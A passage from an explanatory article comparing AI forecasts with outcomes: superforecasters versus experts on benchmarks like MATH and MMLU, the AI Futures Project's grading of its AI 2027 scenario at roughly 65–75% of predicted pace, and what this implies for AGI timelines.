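| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters and the experts both expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and both expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. So the superforecasters' mistakes about AI didn't come simply from pessimism about technology. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts. But their skill at predicting world events didn't help them with AI, where assuming that little will change is a poor starting point.

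Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend. This somewhat supports the forecasters who extrapolate time horizons, though many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which are easier to predict by extending a trend.

### How AI 2027 has fared

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario in more detail than any company leader has graded theirs. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and gave each measure a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading AI companies in the scenario were worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so the pace on this measure was about a third.

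Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. One of the largest shortfalls was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The scenario expected scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Most of the scenario's descriptions of AI agents, as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, were also accurate.

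The grade depends on some awkward choices about what to compare against and how to average. The group's published graph of time horizons contained an error. Horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the model behind it. Averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them by type would also have raised the overall pace to about 75% of what was predicted.

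Lifland and colleagues later raised the figure, to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August. Progress had been fast in the meantime, but they had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and so, presumably, the poor result on SWE-bench Verified. The old and new grades are therefore not strictly comparable.

The scenario's political forecasts have been less accurate. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI developers together in mid-2026 and puts great effort into acquiring chips. The group saw no sign of this in August. It also thought the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario had assumed, and counted its forecast of how prominent AI would become in public opinion as its largest error. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September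 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The group also uses the grade to forecast. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, that transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This assumes the rest of the story will come true at the same pace as the beginning. The beginning mostly extended existing trends, but the later chapters require AI to develop research taste and then transform its own design, so being right about 2025 is only limited evidence for them.

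### From benchmarks to superintelligence

People who expect AGI early and people who expect it late have often made similar short-term predictions, so the accuracy of those predictions does little to settle the dispute. In the AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

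Epoch AI suggests that forecasts differ partly because people who expect the same benchmark scores can disagree about what the scores mean. Erdil's dates are later than Lifland's largely because he believes benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards human-level AI, so a score of 94% on FrontierMath gives him little reason to change his mind.

The survey's other results partly support him. Its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Patel has described this pattern, saying that models become impressive at the pace predicted by those who expect AGI soon, but become useful only at the slower pace predicted by those who expect it later.

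Revenue is the main exception. The same respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. The more optimistic respondents expected revenue to triple, which would have produced only $19 billion even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Customers evidently found AI more useful than this unusually optimistic group had predicted.

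The lack of a visible effect on GDP and employment favours neither side, because both Todd and the sceptics expected it. It is evidence only against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026.

Counting correct forecasts also exaggerates the evidence. FrontierMath scores, programming scores and time horizons all rose quickly because of the faster trend that began with reasoning models in 2024. Someone could therefore have forecast all three correctly mostly by guessing that this trend would last.

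In the 2022 tournament, there was almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions that had been settled and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The long-term forecasts were about risks rather than dates, and few of the settled questions concerned AI. Still, the result gives no reason to think that the best short-term forecasters share one view of the distant future.

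The record is better evidence about particular arguments. LEAP's forecast that time horizons would grow slowly has been inaccurate, so experts who relied on it for their AGI dates should move them earlier. The record is much weaker evidence against the view of someone who expected high scores but thinks that jobs need abilities the tests don't measure. For the same reason, it supports the AI Futures Project's forecasts of coding more than its forecast that superintelligence will follow within a year or two.

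Longer records are more informative but rare. In 2021, Kokotajlo published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that by 2025 it read like a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history of the intervening years. Alexander was by then Kokotajlo's co-author, and one good scenario could be luck. Even so, the scenario covered four years instead of 18 months, and Kokotajlo wrote it before ChatGPT existed.

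In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. The outcome will be a more direct test of the two groups' accuracy.
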